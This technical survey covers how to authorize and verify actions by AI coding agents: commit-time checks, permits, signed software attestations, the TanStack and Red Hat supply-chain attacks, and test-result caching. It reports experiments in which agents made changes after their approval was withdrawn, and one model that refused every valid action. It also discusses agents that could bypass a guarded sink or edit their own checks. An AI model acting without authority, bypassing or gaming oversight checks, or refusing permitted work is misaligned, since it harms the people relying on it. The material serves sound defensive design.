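Valid(J) = complete ∧ trusted ∧ coherent ∧ live ∧ current ∧ ready ∧ bound ∧ eligible.

The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. J is complete if it contains each required claim exactly once, trusted if each claim comes from a service entitled to make it, and coherent if all the claims belong to the same justification. The sink may act if at least one valid J exists. For example, when two managers have each approved the release and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough if it is complete on its own.

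*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) gives a similar list of things to recheck just before a merge or deployment, including the digests of the subject and the policy and whether the approval is still in force. It also has the system use up a single-use approval in the same step. Commit-time authorization does that only if the policy requires it, so without that rule the system still needs a separate count of how many times each approval has been used.

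### How valid claims can add up to an approval nobody gave

The coherence condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make when different services supply the claims. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42:

1. An approver gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8.
3. An approver gives approval 4 for the same change, now at version 8.
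4. The approver revokes approval 4. Approval 3 remains in force because nobody has revoked it.
5. The agent submits the change.

A sink could check the grant and the premise separately. Approval 3 would pass as a grant that is in force, and the premise issued with approval 4 would pass because it matches the ticket's current version. Both claims are authentic and current, so the sink would change the ticket.

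| Evidence offered | Grant in force? | Premise matches version 8? | Separate checks | Commit-time authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own premise | yes | no, it names version 7 | refuse | refuse |
| Approval 4 with its own premise | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's premise | yes | yes | accept | refuse |

No approval in force covers the ticket at version 8. The approver who gave approval 3 had not seen the edit, and the only approval given after the edit is no longer valid. The two methods differ in the order of "every" and "some":

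- Separate checks require that for every kind of evidence there is some valid claim.
- Commit-time authorization requires that there is some justification in which every claim is valid.

To enforce this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. The mixture contains two identifiers, so the sink rejects it. If the approver had revoked approval 3 and kept approval 4, the sink would have accepted approval 4's justification.

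The identifiers work only if the premise records the ticket's version at the time of the approval. If a program instead fills in the version that the agent saw most recently, it would pair approval 3 with version 8 under a single identifier, and the sink would accept the pair. A simpler design, which Santos-Grueiro uses in some tests, puts the version into the approval itself. Identifiers are more useful when an approval depends on facts from several services and the approval service can't confirm all of them.

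Santos-Grueiro tested mixed evidence of this kind with LangChain's approval software. A ticket could be changed using the mixed evidence when the identifier check was removed, but not when it was restored. Santos-Grueiro built that case deliberately, and none of the seventeen product advisories involves mixed evidence. The flaw in separate checks follows from logic, but nobody has shown that it has caused harm in practice.

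### Putting the check inside the write

In CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, a monitor in front of the sink first rejects requests that lack a valid justification. Its approval is provisional because the facts may change before the request reaches the sink. The sink therefore checks again within the operation that makes the change, for instance while it holds a lock on the ticket.

Santos-Grueiro compared several safeguards in a workflow that kept approvals in one service and tickets in another. Five models each prepared the same change to a ticket, and the test then withdrew the approval at a set moment while the ticket stayed at version 7. Each combination produced the same outcome in all fifteen runs.

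| Safeguard | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn between the check and the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | ticket changed | ticket changed |
| Compare the ticket's version within the write | ticket changed | ticket changed |
| Read both services, then write | refused | ticket changed |
| CommitGate with a reservation | refused | refused |

All the safeguards allowed the change when the approval was still valid or when another valid one had replaced it. The test timed each withdrawal to target a particular weakness, so the results confirm the reasoning but do not measure how often such withdrawals happen.

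### Reservations between services

The ticket service can lock its own records but not those of the approval service. An approval that it reads over the network may therefore be gone by the time it writes. CommitGate handles this with a reservation, a temporary permit for one exact action:

1. CommitGate finds a valid justification and asks the approval service for a reservation.
2. The approval service checks the justification again. It then issues a permit that names the approval, the policy version, the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry and a nonce.
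3. The ticket service checks the permit, marks the nonce as used and changes the ticket, all in one step.

If the approver withdraws approval after step 2, the permit still works until it expires. Let τ be the permit's lifetime, and suppose that each service's clock is within ε of the true time. The approval service's clock may be fast by ε, which puts the expiry ε too late. The ticket service's clock may be slow by ε, so it accepts the permit for another ε after that. The change can therefore happen at most

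τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the permit. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, that is eleven seconds. If the release service worked this way and received a permit at 10:20:00, the owner could revoke approval at 10:20:03 and the release could still go out as late as 10:20:11. The same limit applies to dependencies and eligibility, because the approval service checks them only when it issues the permit.

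A shorter lifetime narrows this window, but more permits expire unused. In tests across two cloud machines, with sixteen workers changing different tickets at once, 96.75% of the changes finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and almost all finished within 300, so a system like this can keep the window well below a second. If an approval must end instantly, the approval service has to be able to cancel permits, or the two services have to commit the change together.

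He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe a stricter system that keeps the facts behind an action from changing between the check and the moment the result is permanently stored. This requires every service that can change those facts to cooperate. Their prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit.

CommitGate itself also adds little delay. Its first check took on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. That program also used reservations, so the difference doesn't include all the delay that protection adds. The complete path, with calls to check the evidence, obtain the permit and use it, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Few users would notice this delay because agents take seconds between steps.

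### What agents do when an approval changes

A protected sink would matter less if agents reliably noticed changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using eighteen tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The agent's instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent began preparing the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered another necessary fact, such as a version or the readiness of another worker. The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status.

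The table shows how many of 36 runs completed the task with an unauthorized change when the sink did not check. The Claude Fable 5 results exclude the runs that Anthropic's service declined under a safety category that also flags harmless security work.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
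| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

Agents could not have discovered a withdrawn approval without a signal, so those failures do not reflect on their judgment. But they could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, and each model still completed the task without authority in most of these cases: GPT-5.6 Sol in 8, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11, Gemma in 13, and Fable in 6 of the 11 it answered.

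Notices worked well for the three stronger models. But they help only if they arrive before the agent acts, and in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures the agent had sent the final write together with the preparation. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly always used it, and did little for the others. A designer who can send a notice should therefore send it rather than wait for the agent to ask. Neither method covers a withdrawal of authority that comes after the agent's last look. When the sink checked authority, no unauthorized change went through, as the design guarantees.

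Standard benchmark scores can be high despite these failures. In three shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change to an order or an address. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in all twelve runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave every run full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

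The experiment in which agents fixed bugs in the Requests library and published the result also tested how they respond to a refusal. The agents worked through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all twelve runs in which the approval stood and the service checked it. In another twelve, the owner silently revoked the approval, and the service refused the release. The agents published to staging instead in eleven of these runs and stopped in one. Staging had its own approval, and the release instructions named it as the fallback, so the agents did not have to find a permitted alternative themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed, so their runs provide little evidence of how they respond to refusals.

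### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that every change a protected sink makes has a valid justification when it takes effect. The result depends on several assumptions, and counterexamples in the same work show what goes wrong without them.

The issuers must be honest, because the sink can accept a mixture like the one for ticket 42 if an approval service signs a false claim or reuses an identifier. In one test, Santos-Grueiro made the monitor's source of current facts report stale evidence as current, and the monitor approved every request.

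The policy must be complete, because a sink can check only the facts that its policy lists. Even an atomic check lets a forbidden action through if it checks the wrong facts. Completeness is probably the hardest assumption to meet, because somebody has to foresee every fact that matters. For example, a policy that left out the digest of an approved script would repeat OpenClaw's flaw even under commit-time authorization.

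There must also be no route around the sink. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a related design for agent permissions, tests an action that takes an unprotected path. The action goes through immediately, even though every cryptographic check on the normal path still works. The paper's list of possible routes includes direct calls to a service, shell commands, browser automation, remote agents and recovery procedures. For example, an agent that finds the production password in a settings file may be able to publish A without contacting the release service. In the OpenHands experiment, the repository that received releases was outside the agent's sandbox.

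The check and the change must also happen as one step in the real system. *CONTINUITY*'s prototype does this in a single computer's memory. *CONTINUITY* calls this a simplification, because an outside provider may fail halfway through an action. The Lean proofs likewise describe a model, not the Python services that Santos-Grueiro tested, and they leave out crash recovery. If a crash erased the list of used nonces, an unexpired permit might work twice.

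### What refusals cost

When an agent correctly refuses an action, the task is still unfinished. Each model had 108 runs with a protected sink and a changed fact. In 66 of these, the agent had to stop because there was no permitted way forward. In the other 42, it could continue by renewing a premise, completing a dependency or correcting the request. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Anthropic's service had declined all 13 of the runs in which Fable failed to continue.

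Agents usually recover better if they check the current state before retrying. In the LangChain tests where somebody changed the facts while an approval was pending, the four larger models reread the ticket after a refusal in all 20 of their runs. They then made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

Unnecessary refusals usually come from a premise that covers too much. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the version of an entire ticket, a change to a field the agent never read led to three or four refusals per model. In another test, a single change counter for the whole service blocked all nine harmless cases, while claims limited to facts relevant to the action allowed all nine. Both versions stopped the six harmful cases. A narrow premise is better when the designer can say which facts matter, but leaving out a relevant fact makes the policy incomplete.

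He and Yu let the operator choose between two rules. Under the strict rule, an action fails if any value that the agent used has changed. Under the lenient rule, the system rechecks the proposed effect against current facts and policy, and allows it if a rule written in advance accepts it. EffectGuard does something similar when it lets an email go to a shortened recipient list. The lenient rule completes more work, but it shows only that the effect is acceptable now, and the agent's reasons for choosing that effect may no longer hold.

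Refusals also become more common when several agents work on the same thing. When sixteen workers each held a permit to change the same version of a ticket, the first change created a new version and the sink refused the other fifteen. Longer reservations made no difference, because the permits were for a version that no longer existed. If a person has to approve each new attempt, they will get fifteen more prompts.

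Leaving the decision to the model can have even worse results. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro told each model whether its evidence had passed validation and asked it to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 of 215 invalid actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, giving the need to recheck them as the reason. Sonnet committed no invalid actions and aborted 32 of the valid ones. Qwen committed every valid action and 207 of the 215 invalid ones.

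## Signed attestations about software and what a verifier must match

The release example has so far left out the build step. The release owner approved commit A, which is source code, but customers run a package, say `shop.tar.gz`, that a build service makes from that code. If the test service tests the package, the approval and the test result have different subjects with different digests. A sink can compare only what its evidence contains, so the release service needs further evidence to connect the two.

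Engineers faced this problem long before agents wrote code, because attackers tamper with packages on their way from the developer to the user. Two open projects supply widely used formats for signed statements about software. in-toto defines the general format, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build service should put in such a statement and how a verifier should check it.

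### A test result as an in-toto statement

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. For the test result on the package, slightly simplified, they might contain:

```
_type          in-toto Statement, version 1
subject        name: shop.tar.gz
               digest: sha256 5f1c09...
predicateType  test result, version 0.1
predicate      result: PASSED
               configuration: integration-tests.yaml, sha256 88ab31...
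               passedTests: checkout, refund, login
```

- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format, so that a program knows how to read the rest.
- `subject` lists the things that the statement covers, each with at least one digest.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, which keeps a program from reading a vulnerability scan as a test result.
- `predicate` holds the claim itself. For a test result, this is the outcome, the configuration, a link to the run, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings.

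The digest alone determines whether a statement applies to a file. The name is optional, and issuer and reader can agree on what it means. A subject can have several digests from different algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough. A verifier should decide in advance which algorithms it accepts, or a match on an old, broken algorithm will count.

The test service then puts the statement in an envelope, along with a label for the statement's format and one or more signatures. Each signature covers the statement and the label, so nobody can pass off the same bytes as another kind of message.

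This covers four of the six parts of evidence. The signing key identifies the issuer, and the other fields hold the subject, the claim and the conditions. The test-result format has no field for the time or the permitted use, so the release service has to get the time from elsewhere and set its own rule for how long a result remains valid.

The conditions may also be vague. in-toto's Go library requires a digest for every subject, but only a name, an address or a digest for other resources. A test service could list its database simply as "production copy". The statement would be well formed, but nobody could tell from it that production moved to a newer version at 10:15.

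### How a signed statement comes loose from the file

A statement without a digest applies to anything with the right name. The standard tools guard against this. In-toto's library defines an error for a missing digest, and one client for Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to existing online identities, requires a SHA-256 digest. Homemade records, such as an agent's notes, often lack this protection.

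A package registry's tag, such as `shop:stable`, causes the same problem less visibly. Like a branch name, it can move to a different package between the test at 10:00 and the deployment at 10:20. The signed digest correctly identifies the package that the test service tested, but a deployment command that looks up the tag again doesn't use that digest.

A statement can also contain a correct digest that the verifier never compares with the software. Suppose a release script checks the signature, finds `PASSED`, and deploys whatever `shop.tar.gz` is in the current folder. Those checks succeed whatever the file contains. The script has to compute a digest from the bytes it is about to deploy and compare it with the digest in the statement. If it copies the digest from the statement instead, it compares the statement with itself. If it downloads the package again by tag after the comparison,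 it could deploy different bytes from the ones it checked.

### From the package back to the commit

Build provenance is an in-toto statement in which a build service describes how it made a package. The subject is the package's digest. The predicate records the builder, the type of build, the caller's choices (external parameters), and the source code, libraries and tools used in the build. If commit A is among these inputs, the provenance connects the package to the release owner's approval.

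SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification in November 2025. Its verification guide, SLSA's *Build*, starts with a list that the verifier prepares in advance. Each entry pairs a signing key with a builder and the highest level at which the verifier trusts it. At Build Level 1, provenance exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key. For the release, the checks are:

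1. Check the signature against the keys on the list.
2. Compute the digest of `shop.tar.gz` and compare it with the subject.
3. Check that the predicate type is build provenance.
4. Look up the builder's level, and assume Level 1 if the list gives none.
5. Compare the builder, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values expected for this package.

The last step catches mistakes that the signature can't. If an agent builds the package from its own copy of the repository, the trusted builder will sign accurate provenance, and only comparing the repositories will reveal the problem. An agent might also pass an extra option that leaves out a security module. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any external parameter they don't recognize.

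This is hard to apply when the parameters are a list of commands, because the commands differ from build to build. SLSA suggests keeping the commands in a file in the source repository, so that the caller supplies only the repository. This advice is more useful with agents, because they tend to write commands as they go.

SLSA's list of expected values includes the repository but not the commit, because one set of expectations has to apply to every release of a package. A package built from commit B in the same repository would therefore pass all five steps. Since the release owner approved only commit A, the release service must also require the source commit in the provenance to be A.

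Someone also has to decide which values the verifier should expect. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and report later differences, which works unless the first version was bad. The producer can publish the expected values, or the source repository can define them. An agent that can edit these values can make its own build pass. SLSA recommends preventing any one person from changing a producer's values alone, for example by requiring two people to agree.

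### What a verification summary leaves out

A package may depend on hundreds of others, each with its own provenance. A verification summary lets one party do the checking for everyone else. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines it as an in-toto statement that records the verifier, the package, the place the package is meant for, the policy applied, the result and the levels reached. Anyone relying on the summary checks the signature and the digest, confirms that the key belongs to the named verifier, and compares the intended place, the result and the levels with their own requirements.

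Summaries can also protect confidential information. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* uses them for a development kit whose makers keep the details of their build process confidential. A customer learns that the build met the standard without learning those details.

The same omission limits what the customer can do later. The format has no fields for the builder, the source commit or the build parameters, though it can optionally list the digests of the evidence the verifier used. If somebody discovers in June that a builder was compromised in May, a company that kept the provenance can search for every package from that builder, but a company that kept only summaries without those digests has to ask the verifier.

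A summary can also go stale without any visible sign. The time of verification became optional in version 1.1, and the format recommends a digest of the policy but does not require one. A summary may therefore identify its policy only by an address whose contents have since changed, with no date to show which contents the verifier applied. For a production release, the reader can refuse summaries that lack the time or the digest.

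Programs should also distinguish a missing field from an empty one. An empty count of dependencies means the package has none, while a missing count means the verifier makes no claim about them. A program that treats both as zero would conclude that a package has no dependencies when nobody has checked.

Relying on a summary means trusting the verifier that produced it, and SLSA warns that the summary gives no protection if someone has compromised that verifier. This trust is reasonable when the verifier is better equipped than the reader, but not when the verifier is a script that the agent can edit.

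### Old, frozen and mixed releases

Last year's version of `shop.tar.gz` has a security hole that engineers have since fixed, but it still passes all of SLSA's checks. Its signature is valid, its digest matches, and the right builder made it from the right repository. Provenance describes one package and doesn't show whether a newer one exists.

The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, addresses this with four kinds of signed file. The root file lists the keys that clients should trust. Targets files list packages with their digests and sizes. A snapshot file lists the current version of every targets file, and a small timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. A client follows the chain from the timestamp to the snapshot, the targets and finally the package. This lets it resist three forms of replay:

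| Problem | Example | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| An old version offered as new | An attacker presents last year's package list as the latest | It remembers the version numbers it has accepted and refuses lower ones |
| A client held on old metadata | An attacker blocks new files, so the client never hears of a fix | It refuses the timestamp file once the file's short lifetime ends |
| Pieces from different releases combined | An attacker serves the new list of web packages with an old list of payment packages | It accepts only the combination of versions in one snapshot |

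Each defense has a gap. A newly installed client has no earlier version number to compare against, so at first it relies on expiry dates, which depend on its clock. A client also stays exposed until the timestamp file expires. Separate keys limit the damage from theft, because someone who steals only the timestamp key may keep clients on old versions for a while but can't add a package.

The framework establishes that a package belongs to the current release, but it doesn't check whether the package is malicious. If the publisher's own release process produces a malicious package, clients will still receive it promptly and with the correct versions of other packages.

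### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the names of 42 genuine packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), and the added code stole passwords and keys. All the files carried valid provenance. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers managed this:

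1. TanStack had an automated job that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the privileges of the trusted repository. The attackers proposed a change, and the job ran their code.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different jobs share.
3. The release job later loaded the cache and so ran the attackers' code as well.
4. The code read a short-lived login token from the build machine's memory. With it, the attackers obtained valid signatures through Sigstore and published to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

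Everything in the attestations was true, including that GitHub's hosted builder, TanStack's repository, and the release job on the main branch were involved. But the attestations only recorded which process ran and didn't show that outsiders had been unable to interfere with it. They therefore didn't establish that the package's contents matched the repository's, which a user would naturally assume.

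Kurmi (2026), reporting for the company that detected the attack, wrote that the packages carried Build Level 3 provenance. SLSA disagrees because npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and Level 3 forbids both the poisoned cache and the exposed signing identity. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its requirements do rule out those steps. The verifier should also keep its own list of builders and their levels, because valid provenance looks the same whether or not the builder isolates its jobs.

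Both runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failure" because a test step noticed a problem after the packages were published. This status was visible outside the attestations, but the usual verification tools don't check it. SLSA estimates that an alert for failed runs that publish something would have detected the attack within minutes.

A second attack three weeks later had a different cause. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team reports that attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious commits to several repositories without code review. The build service then correctly built at least 32 packages from the malicious source code, again with valid provenance.

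Stopping the two attacks would have required different defenses. In the table, the TanStack column follows SLSA's analysis, and the Red Hat column is inferred from Unit 42's shorter account.

| Check | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and matching digest | passes the malicious package | passes the malicious package |
| Expected builder and repository | passes it | passes it |
| A builder with Level 3 isolation | blocks the poisoned cache | no help, since the source was already malicious |
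| Signed evidence that someone reviewed the source | no help, since the published source was sound | blocks the package if the policy requires review |
| An independent rebuild from the same source | reveals a difference, if builds are reproducible | reproduces the malicious package |

SLSA version 1.2 made the fourth check possible by adding a Source Track, which records how a commit was made, including who was involved and whether the repository enforced its review rules.

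### Recording how an agent made a change

A signed record of code review relies on somebody being able to explain the change afterwards. When an agent writes the code, its session ends, and the commit doesn't show which model it used, which tools it called or what it read. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose an in-toto statement to record these details. They work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages.

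For the bug fix, the subject would be commit A. The predicate would contain the harness and its version, the tools, the guidelines given to the agent, the task, the person accountable for the result, any reviewers, and the digest of each session's log. It can list both the model requested for the session and the one that generated the responses, which may differ.

Before a merge or deployment, a gate outside the agent's control looks up the evidence for the commit. It checks the signature, type and subject, fetches every log and compares its digest, and then applies the organization's rules, such as requiring the model to be on an approved list. Another model assesses questions that simple comparisons can't answer, such as whether the agent kept to its task, and signs a separate statement.

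Missing evidence has to block the change, and this is easy to get wrong. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped" or "neutral", so a gate that reports "skipped" for commits without evidence would let them through.

In the format's general form, a record can omit the model and the reviewers and still be valid, so the gate's rules must require both. A reviewer's name doesn't show how carefully that person read the change.

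Ordinary Git use can also stop evidence from matching a commit, because tidying the history before a merge gives the commit a new digest. Kainan and Hershman recommend issuing the evidence once the commit reaches the main branch. The evidence is then available for a check before deployment, but not for one before the merge.

Kainan and Hershman also note that the signature can't show whether any sessions are missing. A session that never passed through the recording software leaves no entry, and the record looks complete without it. The recorder and its signing key must therefore be out of the agent's reach. The proposal is only a design so far, and they report no results from running it, so nobody knows how often its records would be incomplete in practice.

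### Authorized and executed

After a release, an auditor may want to know whether the agent was allowed to publish A and whether A is what it published. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that these two facts need separate evidence, and that proof of the agent's identity establishes neither.

In their design, an agent proves that its request satisfies a policy without revealing private details, such as its credentials. The public part of the proof is

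x = (agent, digest of the request, digest of the context, policy version, nonce, time).

Changing any of these makes the proof fail, so nobody can move it to another agent, request or policy. But even if the verifier accepts the proof, it does not follow that

request executed = request authorized.

The agent creates the proof before anything runs, so the proof can't constrain what the agent does afterward. An agent could prove that it may publish A and then publish B through a service that never compares the two. Evidence of execution has to come from something present when the action runs, such as a receipt from the release service or an attestation from protected hardware.

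The prototype ties a proof to one agent and one plan but does not yet cover the context or the execution. Creating a proof took about 0.35 seconds on average and checking it took about 0.31, including program startup. That delay is tolerable once per release but would add up if an agent had to prove every tool call.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to put both kinds of evidence into one record. A gateway allows or refuses each action, a separate component carries out the permitted ones, and a recorder signs every event. A validator later accepts the record only if it is well formed and passes five checks:

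1. The task began under a signed permission that was in force.
2. Every change points to a gateway decision that allowed it.
3. No change follows from a refused action.
4. Each event contains the digest of the one before, so that editing, deleting or reordering events breaks the chain.
5. The recorded inputs and software versions match the stored context, so that an auditor can replay the task.

Rhodes and Kang tested the validator in 10,000 trials with injected actions that bypassed the gateway and 10,000 with altered records. It rejected all of them and accepted every unaltered record. They point out that this follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per task, which was 66% of a very short task and 4% of a batch of fifty.

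The validator can't detect a change that was never recorded. To prevent unrecorded changes, only one component may hold the credentials for making changes, and it must get the recorder's signed acknowledgment before making each one. If the component crashes after the acknowledgment but before the change, the record contains a release that never happened, so an auditor who needs to know the outcome still has to check the sink.

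### Whether more signed records add assurance

A skeptic could argue that more signatures would only have made the TanStack packages look safer. If an attacker controls a build pipeline with probability p, ten statements from that pipeline are all worthless with probability p, just as a single statement would be. Each extra record also costs money to store and check, and a long list of passed checks may discourage people from looking further.

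This objection holds for records that share a weakness, but it has less force against records that would fail for different reasons. An independent rebuild, for example, uses other machines and another cache. If its chance of compromise is q and the two are independent, an attacker controls both with probability p × q, or one in ten thousand when p and q are both 1%. However, two rebuilders that use the same source are both exposed if that source is malicious, which is why a rebuild would not have helped Red Hat.

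Another reply is to limit what each record may prove. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, the verifier keeps a profile of every source of evidence and counts only

trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties this source may establish.

A test service can then establish that tests passed, but any claim it makes about human approval has no effect. In the strict version, the verifier rejects the whole record containing such a claim. One failed test blocks a claim even if nine other records support it, so an agent can't override the failure by producing more evidence.

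The same work ranks checks by independence, from an agent reviewing its own output in the same session up to a separate qualified person or organization. A second call to a model with a new prompt ranks low because it has no separate authority. Even ten reviews by copies of the agent that wrote the code would not satisfy a rule that requires an outside reviewer.

Some records are worth keeping even if they are never used to block a release. When a company learns that a tool was compromised, Kainan and Hershman's logs would let it find the sessions that used the tool and the commits those sessions affected. The logs must be complete for this to work, and they help only after the harm has occurred.

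Little measurement supports any of these replies. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* proposes a test that would compare its full set of rules with simpler ones, including a rule that accepts any signed evidence. The test cases would include genuine evidence for the wrong file, reused approvals and a passing result that hides a failing one. The test would count wrongly accepted and wrongly refused releases and measure reviewers' time. So far, only the rules themselves have been tested, and there are no results from real projects.

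## When a test result stops applying to changed code

An in-toto test result identifies its subject by digest, so a strict verifier rejects the result after any edit to that subject, even a spelling fix in a comment. This is safe but wasteful, because most edits cannot affect most tests. A large test suite can take hours to run, and a coding agent may edit a project dozens of times in an hour. Developers therefore reuse old results and need a rule for when that is sound.

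### When an old result is as good as a new one

Suppose the outcome r of a test depends on n inputs:

r = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

A test's inputs include the code, the test itself, the libraries, the compiler, the settings, and any file or database that the test reads. If none of these has changed since the test ran, a second run would give the same outcome, so the old result still applies. This rule fails for tests that depend on chance, because they can pass once and fail the next time with the same inputs.

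A build cache applies the rule automatically. It computes a key, which is a digest of the inputs it tracks, and stores the result under that key. When somebody requests the same work again, the cache computes the key again and returns the stored result if the key matches. Let A be the set of inputs that can alter the outcome and D the set that goes into the key. Reuse is sound if

A ⊆ D.

If an input affects a test's result but is left out of the cache key, it can change while the key stays the same, and the cache then returns a pass for conditions that nobody tested. Including an input that doesn't affect the result only causes unnecessary reruns. The manual for Gradle, a build tool used mainly for Java, warns about both mistakes.

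Bazel, another build tool, splits a build into small steps and computes each step's key from its declared input files, its command line and its environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program). The test command of the programming language Go instead observes what a test reads:

1. It computes a digest of the compiled test program and its options. Under this digest it finds a list of the files and environment variables that the test read last time.
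2. It computes a second digest from the current values of those variables and from the size and modification time of those files.
3. If a stored pass matches both digests, it prints the pass again, with the word "(cached)" where the running time would be.

Go observes which inputs a test uses, so developers don't have to declare them, but it records only files, directories and environment variables. Suppose the tests for commit A connect to a staging copy of the shop's database, and the engineer upgrades staging and production together at 10:15. An agent reruns the tests at 10:18. The test program and the variable that holds the database's address haven't changed, so Go reprints the pass from 10:00 without contacting the database. A release script that only looks for the word "ok" will treat this as a result from after the upgrade. The option `-count=1` forces Go to rerun the tests.

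All three tools leave some inputs out of the key by default:

| Tool | What the key leaves out | How a false pass can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Bazel | compilers and other tools outside the project's workspace | two developers with different compilers share one result |
| Go | files outside the project, and the contents of files inside it | somebody edits a system-wide settings file that the test reads |
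| Gradle | environment variables that nobody declared, and the minor version of Java | a test passes under one language setting, and the cache returns that pass under another |

A wrong result in a cache also lasts longer than an ordinary mistake, which a developer can clear by deleting all build files and starting again. Gradle's manual warns that a wrong cached result survives a clean rebuild and can reach other people's machines. Bazel's manual suggests letting only the central build system write to a shared cache. This restriction matters more with agents, because an agent that can write to the cache can supply results that its colleagues' builds will accept, much as the TanStack attackers did with altered files.

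Agents also edit files while other work is running. If a file changes during a build, Bazel may cache an invalid result, though an optional setting detects such changes. To avoid a similar problem, Go does not cache a test result if the test read a file modified less than two seconds earlier, since a second edit might not change the file's recorded modification time.

### Choosing which tests to run again

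A cache checks each test separately to determine whether its result can be reused, while regression test selection starts from the change and identifies the tests it could affect. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) compares methods for selecting tests from an existing suite to reuse on a modified program.

A selection method is safe if it picks every existing test whose outcome the change could alter. If T is the whole suite, P the old program and P′ the new one, the selected tests T′ must satisfy

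{t ∈ T : P(t) ≠ P′(t)} ⊆ T′.

The only way to know exactly which tests would give a different result after a change is to run them all, so safe methods select a larger set that is easier to find. One such method records which functions each test executes during a full run. After a change, it selects every test that executed a changed function. Suppose an agent edits the function that calculates sales tax. The checkout and refund tests use that function and the login test does not, so the agent reruns the checkout and refund tests and keeps the old login result.

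This works because a program that executes the same instructions on the same data gives the same answer. The argument needs several conditions:

- The tests do not depend on chance.
- Everything outside the code, such as the database, the libraries and the clock, is the same as before or makes no difference.
- The record is complete. A function-level record misses a price table in a data file, or a plug-in that the program chooses from a settings file.
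- The expected answers are still right. If the tax law has changed, an old test may pass precisely because the code is out of date.

Safety in this sense covers only existing tests. If the agent adds a gift-card feature that no test exercises, the method may correctly select no tests, and the feature remains untested. Safe selection also saves little time when a change touches code that every test uses. Faster methods select fewer tests but will miss some faults.

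### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

Selection assumes that the code which passed is the code that will run. When several people or agents work in parallel, this is often untrue. Suppose the main branch has a function `discount(customer)` that returns 0.2 for members, meaning 20%. Two agents start from the same commit, M:

1. Agent X makes the function return 20 instead of 0.2 and corrects the one place that uses it. All tests pass on M + X.
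2. Agent Y adds a new checkout page that computes price × (1 − discount). Its test expects a $100 item to cost a member $80. All tests pass on M + Y, because 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 80.
3. The edits are in different files, so the version-control system Git combines them without reporting a conflict.
4. On the combined code the item costs 100 × (1 − 20) = −$1,900.

Both test results are authentic and recent, but they apply to M + X and M + Y, and nobody tested M + X + Y. A verifier that requires the tested commit's digest to match the merged commit's digest would reject both results.

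One remedy is to require authors to update each change to the latest main branch and test it again before merging. This is slow on a busy project, because each merge makes all the waiting changes out of date again. With a 20-minute test suite and 30 changes a day, testing them one after another takes ten hours.

A merge queue automates the retesting. GitHub's version builds a temporary branch from the latest main branch, the changes ahead in line, and the new change. It merges the new change only if the required tests pass on that combination. The queue can test M + X and M + X + Y at the same time, on the assumption that X will pass. If X fails, the queue removes it and retests Y without it. In the example, X passes and merges, while Y fails its own checkout test and goes back to its author. A merge queue can catch only what the tests cover, so without Y's test, the negative price would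 have reached customers.

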